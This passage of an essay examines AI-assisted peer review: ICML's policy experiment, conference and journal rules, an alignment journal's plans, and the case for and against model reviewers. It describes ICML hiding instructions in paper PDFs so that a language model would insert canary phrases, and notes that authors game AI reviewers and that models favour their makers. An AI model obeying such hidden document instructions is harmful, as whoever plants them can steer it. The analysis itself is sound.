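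The rule-breaking makes the near-zero effects harder to interpret. Suppose the policies changed scores only by changing how many reviewers used a model. The effect of using a model is then the difference in scores divided by the difference in use. In the comparison of 940 papers, the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference in scores was 0.071 points. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used a model under the permissive policy and 22.5% did under the ban, a gap of 69 percentage points. Using a model would raise scores by at most 0.071/0.69, or about 0.10 points.

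But Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, found a much smaller gap. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4% of those under the permissive policy, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. This raises the limit to about 0.55 points, which could matter a great deal for a borderline paper. Pangram can't detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper, so 0.55 is probably too pessimistic. The experiment compared a ban with limited help, so it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers handed their judgement to a model.

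### The 497 rejected papers

ICML punished some of the reviewers who broke the ban. The organisers had hidden instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its answer, drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the file and copied the answer would probably submit both phrases. The organisers checked every flagged review by hand. They caught 398 reviewers who also had submissions at the conference, and rejected 497 of those reviewers' papers. (Semafor's news report gives the impression that the authors' offence was using AI in their own papers, but it was using AI to review other people's.)

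The method almost never flags an innocent reviewer. ICML estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false match among roughly 53,000 reviews. But it flagged only 1.5% of those reviews, because it misses anyone who rewrites the model's answer or pastes in text without the hidden instructions. The penalty presumably also fell on co-authors who had followed the rules. An essay, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, calls the exercise absurd and predicts that next year reviewers will check papers for watermarks before uploading them.

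A similar trap at NeurIPS 2026 led the computer scientist Sören Auer to initially reject a paper he was reviewing, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). He found hidden instructions in the paper and assumed that its authors were trying to cheat, but changed his mind after he found more in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asked might still do so.

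### Rules differ between fields

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues in May 2026:

| Policy | AI and language-technology conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI use by reviewers | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Allows some uses | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| Runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
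| Has no policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Among venues that allow some uses, the conferences mainly permit help with language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues link the stricter medical rules to publication-ethics recommendations that most medical journals follow. Some journals also inherit their policies from a publisher, so the 48 journals' policies are not all independent.

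Rules on using language models differ between venues, which matters to anyone who reviews for several. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026 bans language models outright, while ACL Rolling Review, which serves language-technology conferences, permits tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 requires reviewers to disclose any use, even cosmetic use. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) lists an economics journal that permits AI if the reviewer discloses it and the tool is guaranteed not to train on the manuscript.

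Disclosure alone doesn't solve every problem. PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, has found reviews that seem to be AI-written but weren't declared as such. It has also seen people publish several reviews in quick succession while properly declaring their AI use. In response, Sansing (2026) expects every review to have a human author (*Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*).

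### The Alignment Journal's plans for a small field

The Alignment journal doesn't plan to restrict AI use. Authors, reviewers and editors may use any tool, but they are responsible for what they write, and reviewers must tick a box to disclose any AI use. The journal would treat repeating a model's error as seriously as repeating a false claim heard from a colleague.

Its first priority is using language models to find reviewers. Alignment research draws on machine learning, philosophy, game theory and other fields whose researchers may not know or cite one another, so a search based on citations can miss suitable people. The editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds.

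The journal also wants a model to check new submissions for significant problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the system proves accurate, it may later return flagged papers automatically. Authors could resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. This moves work from editors to authors, and the founders accept that it is fair only if the problems are consistently real and significant.

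Reviewers may also get an AI report, which costs about $30, but only after they have submitted their own reviews. Waiting could waste some of their time, since the report may raise a point they would have wanted to discuss, but it protects their independence, which AAAI-26 could not guarantee.

A small journal can check its tools by hand, and reputation may discourage careless reviewing in a field where people know one another. But the journal will need years to collect enough cases to measure how often the tools are wrong. It also has a particular reason to keep people in charge of decisions, because some submissions will probably be about the companies that make the models, and Finke and Casper found that several models rate their own makers more favorably.

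### Should a model replace routine human reviews?

The case for replacing human reviewers with models begins with the workload. ICML's submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and AAAI-26 needed a committee of more than 28,000 people. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of this unpaid work falls on early-career researchers. Overloaded reviewers make less reliable decisions, which encourages people to submit weak papers in case they are accepted, and those submissions add to the load.

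The quality of AI reviews is no longer a reason to rule out replacing human reviewers. King and Worthington's editors preferred Claude Opus 4.8's reviews to those of well-paid experts. In Fichtl and colleagues' test on 50 ICLR papers, GPT-5 raised about 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, while one human reviewer raised about 27% of those found by the others. But GPT-5 listed roughly three times as many concerns as a person did, and correcting for this removed most of its advantage, so it found about as much as one more human reviewer would. It also gave higher scores, averaging 6.8 when the human average was 4.3.

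Agents4Science, a venue for papers written mainly by AI agents, went further than AAAI-26 and let AI scores decide which papers advanced. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes a middle course for ordinary conferences, in which a model would reject some papers before people read them and people would rank the rest. The model would pass 80% of papers, so at AAAI-26 it would have rejected about 4,600. The proposal assumes, but does not show, that the model is as accurate as one full review.

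One objection to using a model as a reviewer is that every journal would apply the same judgement. Suppose 30% of human reviewers dislike an unusual method, and a single reviewer decides at each journal. An author who tries three journals would meet a hostile reviewer at all three only 2.7% of the time. If the journals all use the same model and it dislikes the method, all three would reject the paper. Baumann and co-authors found that AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers were less diverse than human ones, and want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until such reviews pass tests of diversity and resistance to gaming.

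Authors would also start tailoring their papers to the model. Bolder wording can already raise AI scores, and an author can run the same model before submitting and revise until the paper passes. More papers would then pass the screening even though their science had not improved.

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues that no AI reviewer can be immune to gaming, because scientific quality doesn't reduce to a fixed set of signs that a machine can detect. Hullman separates integrity checks, such as whether the citations exist and the code reproduces the reported numbers, from attempts to measure a paper's scientific value. Preregistration, replication and robustness are popular measures of value, but each is a proxy that experts dispute. A false result can replicate reliably if every replication has the same flaw, such as test data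 that leaked into a model's training, and a real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. A venue that rewards preregistration also gives researchers less reason to do exploratory work.

The usefulness of a proxy also depends on the question it is used to answer. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much an editor would gain from knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated. Either fact helped the editor judge whether the effect was large relative to the noise, but neither improved the editor's decision about whether the effect had the right sign. She therefore asks the makers of review tools to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, when it fails and how authors are likely to adapt to it.

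Human reviewers also rely on doubtful proxies, so this isn't an argument for leaving review as it is. But they rely on different proxies and apply them inconsistently, which makes it harder to tailor a paper to them. Hullman also doubts that putting a person in charge is enough, since a model's list of flags influences what that person looks at.

Confidentiality is easier to deal with. AAAI-26's contract barred the provider from storing the papers or training on them. A venue has much less control over the chatbots that reviewers choose themselves. In the ICML survey, only 16% of the tools for which reviewers gave a subscription type were enterprise or university versions.

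The hardest question is who is accountable for a decision. ICML could punish reviewers because they had papers of their own to lose, but a model has nothing to lose. Keeping a human name on the review helps only if that person accepts responsibility for it. In a survey of ICML reviewers, 17% of those who had used a model said they would hesitate to stand behind at least some of the claims in their reviews. The other reviewers weren't asked, so using a model may not be the reason for this hesitation.

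Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, suggest a change to peer review in general that would also suit AI reviews. The reviewer who makes a criticism should not also turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. Somebody else should first check the evidence for the criticism, and the paper's authors should be able to challenge it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues think that, of ten common reviewing criteria, only the completeness of reporting can be judged fairly reliably at the time of the decision. They classify novelty and importance among the criteria for which nobody has a reliable answer yet.

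Under such rules, a venue could reasonably let an AI review replace one of three routine human reviews, provided that the AI review carries no score and authors can reply before any rejection. The evidence doesn't support letting the model decide whether to accept a paper. AAAI-26 didn't replace any human reviewers and ICML tested only limited help, so even replacing one review needs a randomised trial, preferably one that follows the papers for several years.

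### A protocol for editors and authors

1. Check the venue's rules and the tool's privacy terms before uploading anyone else's manuscript. If either is unclear, don't upload it.
2. Read the paper and write down a provisional judgement before opening the AI review. Record the model, version and prompt.
3. Accept a criticism only after confirming it in the manuscript, the code or the cited source. Good candidates are contradictory numbers, missing declarations, faulty steps in a proof and references that don't support the sentence. Somebody competent has to work through the mathematics.
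4. Treat comments on novelty, importance, missing literature and the field's normal practice as questions to investigate or put to a specialist. Do the same when the model says that something is missing, and search the appendices first. An author should also ask whether a requested experiment would change the conclusion before running it.
5. Don't use a raw score as a cut-off. A ranking can help to decide which papers need another reader.
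6. Discard a stated probability if the claim has no clear test, if the number comes from a single answer, or if the model saw only one side's evidence. Discard it too if it changes materially when only the community's name or the user's hopes change.
7. If the probability survives those checks, compare the answers to different wordings, including the negation, with the point at which the decision would change. Suppose an editor would ask for a replication if a result had less than a 40% chance of being true. If one wording gives an average of 35% and another gives 50%, the editor should ignore both numbers and decide on other grounds.
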